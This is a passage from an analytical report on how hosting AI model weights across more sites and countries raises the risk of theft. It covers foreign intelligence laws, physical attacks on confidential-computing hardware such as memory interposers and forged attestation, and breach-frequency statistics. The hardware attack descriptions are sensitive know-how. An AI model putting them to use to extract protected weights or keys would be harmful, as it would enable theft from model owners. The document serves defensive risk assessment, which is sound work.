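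AWS doesn't offer Fable 5.1 in its Chinese regions, so China's National Intelligence Law would matter for that model mainly through Chinese companies and citizens who work at sites elsewhere. Whether their duties under the law extend abroad is disputed, according to Wikipedia's *National Intelligence Law*.

Under section 69 of India's Information Technology Act 2000, the central government or a state government can also order the decryption of any information stored in a computer, for reasons that include defence, public order and the investigation of any offence. The person in charge of the computer must provide access and technical help, and can go to prison for up to seven years for refusing. The section plausibly covers weights on a server in Mumbai, since they are information stored in a computer.

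Saudi Arabia has proposed giving up some of its authority over foreign data. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* describes three kinds of data centre that the country's draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 would create. A private hub would serve only a foreign government, an extended hub would serve an outside operator, and a virtual hub would serve the customers of a provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia.

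The law of a foreign "guest country" would apply in the first two kinds of hub, on terms that country had agreed with Saudi Arabia, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). Weights in an extended hub could therefore come under US law if the United States signed such an agreement. A virtual hub is designed to protect customers' content, so it might not protect the provider's own model.

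The draft also makes an exception for emergencies, when Saudi authorities could intervene in a private hub and, unless the parties agreed otherwise, in an extended hub, according to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law*. As of May 2026 the draft had not become law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, so foreign companies could not yet rely on it.

There seems to be no public case of a state using any of these laws to obtain a closed model's weights. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments, including close allies, may be able to compel companies to disclose data, but gives no example involving weights. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because such orders can be secret. In the Apple case, two members of the US Congress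 wrote that Britain had let the company brief the US attorney general and vice-president but forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

### Risk that rises with each country

If officials force an operator to copy the weights from a site in one city, they have no need for the identical copies in three others. The first site in a country therefore carries nearly all of that country's legal risk. Let h be the yearly chance of losing the weights through one host country's laws, and k the number of host countries, not counting the owner's own. The home country's legal risk is part of c in the floor model, since it applies wherever the sites are. The total is then:

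P = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − h)^k (1 − q)ⁿ

The table uses the earlier illustrative values of 5% for c and 0.02% for q, with 0.5% for h.

| Host countries (k) | 20 sites | 40 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| 20 | 14.4% | 14.7% |

Doubling the number of sites adds less than half a percentage point in every row, while going from one host country to ten adds more than four points. With these values, a new country's laws add as much risk as the local hazards of 25 sites.

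Later sites in the same country may still add a little risk. A second Indian site could come under another state government with its own power to use section 69. It would also give officials more employees to pressure, some of whom might have more access than those at the first site.

A company's first site in a country adds less risk if the state could already reach the company in other ways. For example, if a company with only an office there faced a yearly risk of 0.2%, and a site would raise this to 0.5%, the site would add only 0.3 percentage points. For a company with a large British office, a first British data centre might add little risk beyond the chance that the state seizes it or gives orders to the people who run it.

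As with sites, one risky country can outweigh many safe ones. Suppose ten host countries each have a risk of 0.05%, and an eleventh has a risk of 4%. The eleventh contributes 89% of the total risk, so leaving it out reduces the risk eight times as much as leaving out the other ten. An owner should therefore pay more attention to which countries host its weights than to how many do.

These risks can change quickly after an election, a coup or a new security law. An owner that can delete its weights remotely may be able to leave before anyone issues an order, but only if it has decided in advance what would make it leave. Leaving is harder once local customers depend on the service.

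### When keys held abroad help

An owner can store encrypted weights at a foreign site and keep the key in another country. When a replica starts, a key service outside the host country sends the key to the replica's machine, which decrypts the weights into memory. Officials who seize the stored files or a switched-off server get only encrypted data. The owner can also set the key service to reject further requests from the host country, though replicas already running may keep working.

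This arrangement can protect local staff as well. Under Britain's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, a person prosecuted for withholding a key who produces enough evidence that they didn't have it is acquitted unless prosecutors prove otherwise beyond reasonable doubt. A technician who never had the key should therefore have a good defence. Google's email service had a similar advantage before the CLOUD Act. Only its US-based employees could open customers' accounts, wherever Google kept the data, so foreign authorities had no local employee who could do it for them.

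Keeping the key abroad doesn't help if officials can reach the weights after the machine has decrypted them. The state can order an administrator with login access to a running server to copy its memory. The legal duties to give technical help in India and to cooperate in China could cover such an order. To prevent this, the owner must ensure that nobody at the site has such access. The owner may also need confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and releases keys only to approved software. Even then, officials who hold the machines could try to tamper with the hardware.

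The state may also target the owner instead of the site. A British notice can require action outside the UK, and any government can threaten a company's licence or detain its local managers until someone abroad releases the key. Whether the company gives in depends on how much it values its business and its people there. An owner that makes it technically impossible for local employees to comply may also expose them to punishment.

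Air-gapped installations, such as those Google sells, can't fetch a decryption key from a service abroad. Unless someone carries in the key for every restart, it has to be stored on site, in hardware that officials could seize along with the weights.

Suppose the yearly risk in one country is an illustrative 0.5%, with 0.2 percentage points from seized drives and switched-off servers, 0.2 from orders to people who can reach running machines, and 0.1 from pressure on the owner abroad. Holding the key in another country removes the first part, which lowers the risk to 0.3%. If the owner also blocks local access to running machines and this works nine times out of ten, the risk falls to 0.12%. The new country's laws would then add as much risk as six sites instead of 25.

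### The owner's own government

Keys kept in the owner's home country are within reach of that country's government, which can usually compel the company, its executives and most of its engineers. Closing foreign sites would not reduce this risk.

The US government has also tried to control where weights may go. Its AI diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, restricted worldwide exports of advanced AI chips and the weights of leading closed models (unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how the rule sorted countries into three tiers, with exemptions for 18 countries in the top tier and the tightest limits for a group that included China. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before most of it was due to take effect. If the rule had survived, an owner might have needed a licence to put a copy in a new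 country, but not to add a second site in a country where it already had permission.

The US government kept its power to restrict access to models and used it in a June 2026 order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and a more capable model, Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to the newsletter Silicon Sands News (2026).

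AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. Anthropic complied but objected that the order gave no details of the national security concern, and argued for a transparent process set out in law. Silicon Sands News reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June but kept the right to reimpose them.

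Anthropic's statement doesn't mention a demand for the weights, and the order cut off users without giving anyone a new copy. The order is still a clear example of a common cause, because one letter stopped the service at every site in every country. A similar order could also leave a foreign site without the local engineers who maintain it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality.

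China may introduce limits of its own. Silicon Sands News cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's best models, including unreleased ones. The officials had not made a decision at the time.

In the Gulf, the United States relies largely on conditions attached to chip sales. In May 2025 President Trump announced deals to supply advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and to build very large data centres there. The Cipher Brief reported worries that the technology could leak from the Gulf to China. That November the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia on condition that both met security and reporting requirements, but it announced few details of them.

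Licence conditions on chips don't necessarily cover the weights that a developer later loads on them. US regulators have no jurisdiction over data centres abroad, as Lawfare points out, so they can't simply apply domestic security standards there. A licence condition can partly make up for this, because the US government can threaten to stop supplying chips. But the condition can't prevent the host government from ordering its own citizens to help it get the weights.

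If a host government demands the weights and the home government forbids their export, the company that owns them has to break one country's law. The home government usually has more power over the company's executives, so the company will probably refuse the host's demand. Its staff in the host country are the most likely to suffer for that refusal.

### The case for foreign sites

The Brookings paper argues that whether foreign hosting is acceptable despite these risks depends on the host's laws, who runs the facility and what work it does. Serving a model benefits more from a foreign site than training one does, because answering users from nearby reduces delays and can lower network costs.

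An ally also has reasons not to take the weights. It may depend on the owner's country for defence, and it may be able to buy the access it wants. The Apple dispute shows that such ties can help but may not be enough. Two senior British officials told the Financial Times in July 2025 that their government was looking for a way out of the clash with Washington, but by October British sources said the US administration had stopped pressing them to withdraw the order.

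Many governments want more control over the AI services their countries depend on. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends offering leading closed models to trusted foreign markets and open-weight models to markets that insist on local control. An open-weight model avoids the legal risk because the host government has no secret weights to take. But customers may get a less capable model, and an owner can't use this approach for a model it considers too dangerous to publish.

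Another option is to build abroad but keep the operator American. The Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* argues that US-operated cloud services are typically more secure and quicker to set up than hardware sold alone. CNAS (2025) favours continuing to build secure data centres with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, subject to safeguards. A US operator can choose who gets access and where to keep the keys, but its local subsidiary is still subject to local courts.

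A contract can require the host company to report any government demand, challenge it in court and give the owner time to respond, but it can't override a law that compels disclosure or forbids the company to tell the owner. A treaty is stronger because it binds the government itself. In 2017, Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to create the first data embassy, a data centre in one country that comes under another's jurisdiction, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Saudi Arabia's draft law would extend the idea to private operators. But a treaty works only as long as the host government honours it, and that government still controls the land under the data centre.

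Where no such protection exists, an owner may be able to serve customers in one country from a site in another, as AWS does when it routes requests between regions. This avoids placing a copy under the control of the customers' government, but it won't work for customers whose rules require their data to stay in the country. For those customers, the owner has to decide whether the extra business is worth the legal risk of a first local site.

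## Physical access at new sites

A second site in the same country adds little legal risk, but it adds another building where people can get physical access to the machines. Technicians, cleaners and builders may pass within reach of a server that holds the weights, and a burglar may break in. An owner can monitor and restrict the network that a remote intruder depends on, but those defences may not stop someone who works directly on the hardware.

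### What someone in the building can attempt

The simplest physical attack is to carry equipment away, which bypasses any limit on data leaving over the network. One drive can hold a terabyte or more. RAND's example server, capped at 400 kilobytes an hour, would take about 285 years to send out one terabyte. If the drive is encrypted, the thief also needs the key.

Attackers with physical access may be able to obtain an encryption key by measuring signals from working hardware. IAPS warns that electromagnetic radiation and changes in power draw can reveal such secrets. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) adds fan power and the sounds a processor makes. A typical key is 32 bytes long, about 30 billion times smaller than a one-terabyte model, so even a very slow leak would be enough to steal it. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such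 measurements, but independent researchers can't easily check because the designs are secret.

An attacker can also tamper with hardware before anyone installs it. IAPS lists cables, cooling and power systems as possible targets, as well as servers. It considers parts made in China especially risky, but sees a risk in other parts too. There is little public evidence of such tampering. Lee's main example is a 2018 report of an attack through the server maker Supermicro. The company denied the report, which remains disputed.

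### Risks that follow the site and risks that follow the supplier

Opening a new site adds to some of these risks much more than to others.

| Source of risk | What it mostly grows with |
|---|---|
| Guards, visitors and builders | Number of sites |
| Theft or careless disposal of drives | Number of sites, unless one contractor or procedure serves them all |
| Tampering with a delivery on its way to a site | Number of deliveries |
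| Tampering with a component at the factory | Number of suppliers |
| A flaw in a chip's design | Number of chip designs in use |

Factory tampering can reach a large fleet even if very few parts are bad. Suppose one in 10,000 network cards of a certain model has a back door, each site uses 2,000 of them, and the bad cards are spread at random. One site has an 18% chance of receiving at least one bad card. Ten sites have an 86% chance between them, and 50 sites are almost certain to receive one. If the attacker knows which cards are going to an AI company, nearly all the risk is already present at the first site. Buying from a second supplier gives the attacker another factory to try, much as a second software stack adds another set of flaws.

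A new site can be at least as secure as an old one. IAPS points out that security features are simpler and cheaper to include in a building's design than to add later, and some can't be added later at all. But a site under construction has many contractors and deliveries, and its guards don't yet know who belongs there.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights after a replica has decrypted them for use. The usual sequence, which Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, sets out in more technical terms, is as follows:

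1. The processor creates a protected area and encrypts whatever that area writes to memory, using a key that stays inside the chip. The server's operating system and the cloud provider's administrators can't read the contents.
2. When software starts in the protected area, the processor takes a fingerprint of it. It puts the fingerprint in a report, along with the chip's security version, and signs the report. A certificate from the chip's maker confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
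3. The weights' owner runs a key service, which checks the certificate and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If everything matches, the key service sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. The software there decrypts the weights.

The second and third steps are called remote attestation. Early versions of confidential computing covered only a server's main processor. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Nvidia extended the protection to its accelerators, starting with the Hopper generation, as large language models moved more work onto them.

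If confidential computing works as intended, the model's owner has to trust the chip's maker, but no longer has to trust the provider's administrators or operating system. That would greatly reduce the risk from local staff, because a technician with a login to the server would see only encrypted memory.

Attestation shows what software is running but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a connection that relies on attestation from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation proof to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

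### Attacks that cost less than a laptop

In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers published four physical attacks on confidential computing. Each uses a small device attached to a server's memory. The attacks affect Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. DDR4 and DDR5 are the previous and current generations of server memory.

| Attack | Published | Products affected | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
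| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | SGX with DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 |

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, said its device extracted sensitive information from highly protected cloud servers. The WireTap team extracted the keys that Intel's processors use to sign attestation reports, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker with such a key can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one.

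In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did the same on newer hardware, using a fully updated Intel machine. They also ran AI work with no protection while passing the checks for Nvidia's confidential computing, by presenting proof from a different computer.

Earlier attacks on DDR5 could only observe memory, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes one that interferes with it. On Intel's TDX in its default mode, the researchers read a protected machine's memory and then restored the original data, so the victim had no sign of the attack. A stronger optional mode would block this. They also forged an attestation report for a machine of their own, which the stronger mode would not prevent.

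The equipment is no longer much of an obstacle. Chuang and colleagues report that an earlier estimate put the cost of this kind of attack at about $170,000, and say that hobbyists could now do it with second-hand parts. Even $170,000 is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

Getting the necessary access is harder. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that TEE.fail takes three minutes and requires control of the server's operating system as well as physical access. DDRop also requires control of the server's software and one brief visit, according to *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026). A burglar would therefore need a hacker's help, and a remote hacker would need somebody in the building, but a dishonest administrator who works on site might manage alone.

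### How the makers replied

Intel and AMD didn't dispute the results, but said that such attacks were outside their threat models, the sets of attacks their products are designed to resist. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research did not change its position that attacks with these devices are out of scope. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, and gave the same answer about a related attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

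A fix would be difficult anyway. Intel's older SGX for personal computers had stronger memory protection but covered only 512 megabytes, about 1/2,000 of a one-terabyte model. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up some of that protection to cover up to a terabyte on servers, and has indicated that an update can't restore it on current processors. As of 2026, Sakurai considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic.

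Chipmakers do sometimes address attacks outside their threat models. In December 2025, AMD released updates for a different flaw that required physical access, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the flaw as out of scope. In November 2026, AMD announced chips designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. Those chips belong to its Versal line, not to the processors in ordinary cloud servers.

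The makers of confidential computing hardware assume that nobody hostile will touch it. A model owner who relies on this hardware therefore also relies on guards, visitor rules and locked racks at every site.

### How one broken chip can expose every site

An attacker who steals a chip's signing key may not need to enter any of the owner's buildings. If the key service accepts every genuine chip of the right model, the attacker could buy a server containing one, extract the chip's signing key in private and use it to forge a report. The attacker would still have to reach the key service and obtain the encrypted weights. But guards and the number of sites would not affect the key extraction or the forgery, so the risk from those steps belongs in c, the shared part of the floor model.

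Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all share one master key. They extracted a private key from one machine's protected area and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data.

One remedy is for the owner to list approved processors by their unique identifiers, so that the key service can refuse any others. Under Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each identifier. Checking a certificate takes about five milliseconds, and the organisation can revoke it when it sells the machine or suspects tampering. A signing key stolen from a chip doesn't defeat the check, because the maker's certificate ties the key to that chip. Sakurai argues that the scheme would also make diverted connections much less dangerous, since an attacker could divert them only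 to another approved machine.

Other schemes differ mainly in who vouches for the machines. AMD gives cloud providers their own signing keys. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's version, a signed statement that a machine belongs to a named owner. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of where machines are. It may send members to witness a machine in person, and a majority of members must approve each new entry.

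A list of this kind turns a risk shared across sites into one specific to each site. Suppose that forged reports from outside machines pose a 1% yearly risk of losing the weights, and that physical attacks add a yearly risk of 0.01% at each of the owner's sites.

| Sites | Any genuine chip accepted | Only listed chips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The list removes 83% of the risk with 20 sites but only a third with 200. The remaining risk is almost proportional to the number of buildings. A list also can't show whether a guard let the wrong person in. Sakurai's scheme does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, and it leaves the organisation responsible for its own physical security and purchasing.

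Attackers can exploit some flaws in chip designs without visiting the site. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that can read protected memory or forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys. Like shared software flaws, these flaws expose every site with the affected chip. Listing approved chips wouldn't help if the attacker had already taken over the software on a listed machine.

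### Leased and customer-run buildings

The owner of the weights often doesn't control the building. A cloud provider hires the guards at its own data centers. In a leased hall, the landlord may control the doors, power and cooling while the tenant's staff maintain the servers. At a customer-run site, including some that Google and AWS equip, the customer controls the premises and may also maintain the hardware.

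Confidential computing gives a model's owner less assurance at sites where the owner has less control over the building. The technology is meant to let someone use a machine without trusting the company that runs it, but *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that users must still trust the machine's location and operator because of physical attacks.

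A model's owner has some reason to trust a large cloud provider. The provider has a reputation to lose, its technicians usually don't know which customer's data a server holds, and a stranger who opens a rack may have only minutes. A customer with a dedicated installation, however, knows exactly which machines hold the weights. Its staff could have months alone with them, and could practise first on a similar server bought elsewhere. Few customers would want to steal a model, but a spy working for one would have the same opportunities. If, for illustration, the annual risk of physical theft is 0.5% at a customer-run site and 0.01% at a provider-run site, one customer-run site adds as much risk as 50 provider-run sites.

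Listing approved processors doesn't solve this problem, because the customer's machine is on the list. The model's owner could ask for sealed racks, cameras its own staff can watch, and unannounced inspections. An air-gapped site rules out live monitoring from outside, so the owner would have to rely on seals and visits, and might learn of tampering only months later. Contracts can set out who may open a rack and who must be present. They are easier to enforce against a landlord that wants to keep a tenant than against a government that bought the installation to be independent of its supplier.

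The owner can also install a smaller or older model, which may meet the customer's needs and would do less damage if stolen. RAND's SL4 ban on third-party access seems to rule out running a company's best model on hardware that a customer maintains.

### Splitting up the UAE campus

Physical attackers may want to destroy a site instead of stealing from it, and the best defence against such destruction is often to have more sites. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the United Arab Emirates was revising its plan for a single AI campus of ten square miles (about 26 square kilometres) outside Abu Dhabi. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report, whose six unnamed sources described a network of smaller sites spread across the country. Reuters could not establish whether the new plan had final approval, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

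The change followed Iranian missile and drone attacks in March that damaged two nearby AWS data centres in the UAE. Their services were still disrupted in September. A month after the strikes, Iran's armed forces released a video that named the campus, Stargate, as a target and showed it on a map beside an air base that hosts American aircraft. Planners have since discussed putting facilities underground, building the most sensitive military ones inside mountains, and surrounding sites with air defences.

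Dispersal helps keep a service running. If the UAE built ten equal sites, for example, a strike that destroyed one would remove a tenth of the capacity instead of all of it. But ten sites would also be more to guard. A square campus of 26 square kilometres has a boundary of about 20 kilometres, while ten square sites with the same combined area have about 64 kilometres of boundary, along with ten sets of gates, guards and visitors.

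Ten sites wouldn't necessarily carry ten times the theft risk of one campus. The host country's laws would be the same, as would the suppliers and chip designs if the plan changed nothing else, so only the local part of the risk would multiply. Hardening could reduce that part at each site. For example, an underground hall with one entrance is easier to guard than a large building with many. For ten sites to be no riskier than one campus, each would need about a tenth of the campus's local risk. Air defences and blast-resistant concrete would do little to achieve that reduction, because they don't stop a technician with a valid badge from stealing the weights.

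An owner with ten sites could serve a model from all of them, or load its weights at only three and use the rest for less sensitive work. Using three leaves seven fewer places to steal the weights from, but an attacker who learned which three held them could stop the service by disabling only those sites.

A data centre damaged in a strike may be easier to steal from. Staff may have fled, doors and alarms may not work, and rescue crews and salvage workers may come and go for weeks. Machines that have lost power hold only encrypted weights, so the risk of theft depends mainly on where the keys are. The owner could set its key service to withhold keys from a site after a strike until its staff had accounted for the drives and inspected the servers for tampering.

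## What breach records show about size and frequency

Too few thefts of model weights have become public to test these models directly. Other data breaches are far more common, and researchers have used public records of them to study whether larger organisations suffer more breaches in proportion to their size. A simple way to describe the relationship is a power law:

breach frequency ∝ size^b

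The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and b is the size exponent. A company ten times as large has 10^b times as many breaches, which is ten times as many if b is 1, about 3.2 times as many if b is 0.5, and the same number if b is 0.

If size were measured by the number of sites, independent and equally secure sites would give an exponent of 1. A fixed risk that every site shares would give an exponent of 0, and the floor model, which adds the two risks, would give one between 0 and 1. An exponent above 1 would suggest that each site becomes less secure as the company grows, for example because the same security budget is spread over more sites.

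### Companies on US stock exchanges

In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) estimated b for 4,950 companies listed on US exchanges. They merged the two largest databases of personal data breaches and found 735 breaches at 400 of these companies between 2006 and 2015. They measured company size by stock-market value, and for each victim they used the value on the day before the breach so that a later fall in the share price couldn't distort it.

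Wheatley and his co-authors then compared the victims' sizes with those of all the companies. For example, if companies worth about $10 billion made up 5% of all companies but accounted for 20% of the breaches, their breach rate would be four times the average. They plotted this comparison across the whole range of sizes on logarithmic scales, where a power law appears as a straight line with slope b. Between $100 million and $100 billion, the line was roughly straight, with a slope of 0.6.

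With that exponent, a company ten times as large has about four times as many breaches, and one a thousand times as large has about 63 times as many. The risk per dollar of market value therefore falls as companies grow, even though each company's total risk rises. Nine of the ten largest companies had suffered at least one breach, compared with about 8% of the whole group, and HSBC had suffered 17.

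Wheatley and colleagues suggest two reasons for an exponent near 0.6. The first is that a company's exposure to attackers may grow more slowly than the company, just as the surface area of a solid object that keeps its shape grows as its volume to the power 2/3. The second is that breaches happen to parts of companies. Sony, for example, lost data from its PlayStation Network in 2011 and from its film studio in 2014. Earlier research had found that a company's largest unit grows roughly as company size to the power 2/3, while the number of units grows as size to the power 1/3. Because 0.6 is close to 2/3, Wheatley and colleagues think the largest unit, which may house the main computer system, could determine the risk.

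If every unit instead added the same independent risk, breaches would rise in proportion to the number of units, but only as about the 1/3 power of market value. A low exponent for one measure of size is therefore compatible with proportionality to another. The explanation based on the largest unit is still a guess. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) say in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* that it needs more direct analysis, and that academic researchers lack data on how much sensitive information each company holds.

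An earlier paper, Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), reports a larger exponent, but for the severity of breaches rather than their frequency. It found that the number of records lost in the very largest breaches grows as organisation size to the power 1.3. This has little bearing on model weights, since every copy contains the complete weights.

### Six revenue tiers

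A newer and larger set of records gives a similar exponent, but only when certain firms are compared. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the research firm Cyentia Institute, draws on a commercial database of more than 150,000 security incidents. It sorts the victims into six tiers by annual revenue and compares the number of incidents in each tier with the number of firms in it. A ratio above 1 means that a tier has more incidents than its number of firms would suggest.

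The table also includes figures from the study's appendix on a firm's chance of having at least one incident in a year, relative to the median for all organisations.

| Annual revenue | Incidents relative to firms, about 2009 | Incidents relative to firms, latest | Relative chance of an incident in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 million | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
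| $100 million to $1 billion | 17 | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 110 | 32 | 1.20 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 530 | 77 | 2.49 |
| More than $100 billion | 3,600 | 620 | 3.46 |

Cyentia doesn't calculate an exponent, but the table implies one. If each tier's typical firm is ten times as large as the one below, the top tier is five steps of ten above the bottom one. The latest incident figures rise by a factor of 620/0.53, or about 1,170, so:

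b ≈ log₁₀(1,170) / 5 ≈ 0.61

The same calculation for about 2009 gives 0.84. These estimates are rough, partly because the top and bottom tiers are open-ended, so their typical firms may not be exactly ten times larger or smaller than those in the next tier. Using only the four middle tiers avoids that problem and gives 0.52 for the latest figures and 0.84 for the earliest.

The latest estimate is close to the 0.6 that Wheatley and his co-authors found, even though they used market value, older records and only personal data breaches. This agreement makes it somewhat less likely that 0.6 is an accident of one method, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both studies depend on what companies disclose.

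### The same study also implies 0.15

In the last column of the table, by contrast, the relative chance of an incident rises only from 0.60 to 3.46 across the same five steps, which implies an exponent of about 0.15. At that exponent, tenfold growth would raise a firm's risk by about 40%.

The main reason for the gap is the choice of denominator. To compare incidents with firms, Cyentia used counts of all firms in each tier from the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet. To estimate the yearly chance of an incident, it counted only organisations in the incident database, all of which have had at least one recorded incident. Most small firms never appear there, and leaving them out makes small firms look much riskier. Nearly all giant companies probably do appear, so their figures hardly change.

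Suppose 100 out of 100,000 small firms and 30 out of 100 giant firms have an incident this year. The rates are 0.1% and 30%, so the giants' risk is 300 times as high. If the database includes every firm that had an incident, but only 1,000 of the small firms and 90 of the giants in total, the rates become 10% and 33%, and the giants' risk appears only about 3.3 times as high.

The yearly chance also counts each firm only once, which lowers the figures for very large firms that have several incidents in a year.

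Cyentia defends its choice as the more cautious one for managing risk, because nobody knows how many organisations exist worldwide and firms that will have incidents have probably had one before. That makes sense for a small firm that wants a prudent estimate of its own risk. The count of all firms is better for measuring how risk changes with size, because it doesn't select firms by whether they have already had an incident. The 0.15 is closer to a measure of how much size matters among firms that have had one.

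### Falling risk at the largest firms

Cyentia estimates that the yearly chance of an incident at a typical firm rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. The chance fell at companies with revenue above $100 billion, but the study gives two figures for the drop, 50% in its summary of key findings and a third in a later section.

The floor model assumes that each site's risk stays constant as sites are added. If the biggest companies have become safer while growing, that assumption may be too pessimistic for a well-funded owner with a good security team. Cyentia can only speculate about the causes, which might include larger security budgets, stricter regulation or a shift by criminals towards easier victims.

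*Cyberattacks and Firm Size*, a 2025 paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, is another model-based source, and it suggests that defences do not improve steadily with size. It uses scores that the company CyberCube gives to thousands of firms. Exposure to attack rises with revenue in every sector, but scores for security preparedness are fairly high for very small firms, lowest for firms with revenue of $1 million to $10 million, and highest for the largest.

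The paper's explanation is that small firms have little worth stealing and large ones can afford dedicated security teams, while mid-sized firms attract attackers but can't afford strong defences. These scores come from CyberCube's model, not from observed breaches, so they can't confirm an exponent. They suggest, though, that a single value of b may hide a group of poorly defended mid-sized firms. A large AI developer that rents space from a small hosting company may be adding a site run by a firm in that group.

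### Counting machines instead of money

A company's revenue is a poor measure of how many machines an attacker could target. An online retailer and an oil company with equal revenue may have very different numbers of servers, so studies that count computers or software flaws should be more relevant to a fleet of model servers than studies that use revenue.

One such study, the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 3* (2019), examined how quickly organisations fix known flaws. It covered more than two billion flaws at nearly 300 customers of Kenna Security, which commissioned it. Half of the flaws were still open after 100 days and about a quarter after a year. Organisations of every size could fix only about one in ten of their open flaws each month. According to the institute's commentary on the volume, every tenfold increase in open flaws came with a roughly tenfold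 increase in flaws fixed.

Large organisations fix more flaws, but only in proportion to the number they have, so the exponent for fixing capacity is close to 1. Smaller firms also tended to fix their flaws sooner. If the number of flaws grows with the number of machines, a bigger company has proportionally more open flaws at any moment, so better patching probably doesn't explain a breach exponent as low as 0.6. The sample may not be typical, since all the organisations were paying for a service that helps them decide what to fix.

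A study of internet-facing machines found a modest advantage for large companies. Dark Reading's *Study Exposes Breadth of Cyber Risk* reports serious exposure rates of 4.6% for companies with fewer than ten employees and 1.8% for those with more than 100,000. Wade Baker, Cyentia's founder, pointed out that a low percentage at a large company can still mean many exposed machines. If these are percentages of machines, and the number of machines is proportional to the number of employees, a company with 10,000 times as many employees would have about 3,900 times as many exposed machines. That implies an exponent of about 0.9 for the number of weak points, well above the 0.6 for breaches.

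Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019), in *Risky Business*, measured botnet activity, in which criminals control infected computers remotely, at 36,982 organisations during 2015. They divided each organisation's infections by its number of employees, although they would have preferred to use its number of computers. They also informally tried the number of internet addresses as a measure of size and got similar results.

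Dividing by size assumes that infections grow in proportion to size, so the study can't test whether b is 1. Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues, in *Rotten apples or bad harvest?*, criticise this kind of division in research on internet abuse because it ignores other differences between networks and because the size estimates contain errors.

The botnet study is more useful for suggesting causes within an organisation. Organisations that made mistakes setting up encrypted connections, or that exposed risky services to the internet, tended to have more infections per employee. An expired security certificate is unlikely to cause an infection directly. Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest think poor practices and infections share a cause, which they call security immaturity, because an organisation that is careless about one thing is often careless about others. Six measures of such practices accounted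 for about 46% of the variation in infection rates among organisations that had infections.

For a fleet, this resembles the earlier example of a standard design that might be good or poor. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017) found a smaller effect at web-hosting companies. After adjusting for company size, measures of security and patching explained 10% to 19% of the variation in how often criminals abused the companies' services for phishing and malware.

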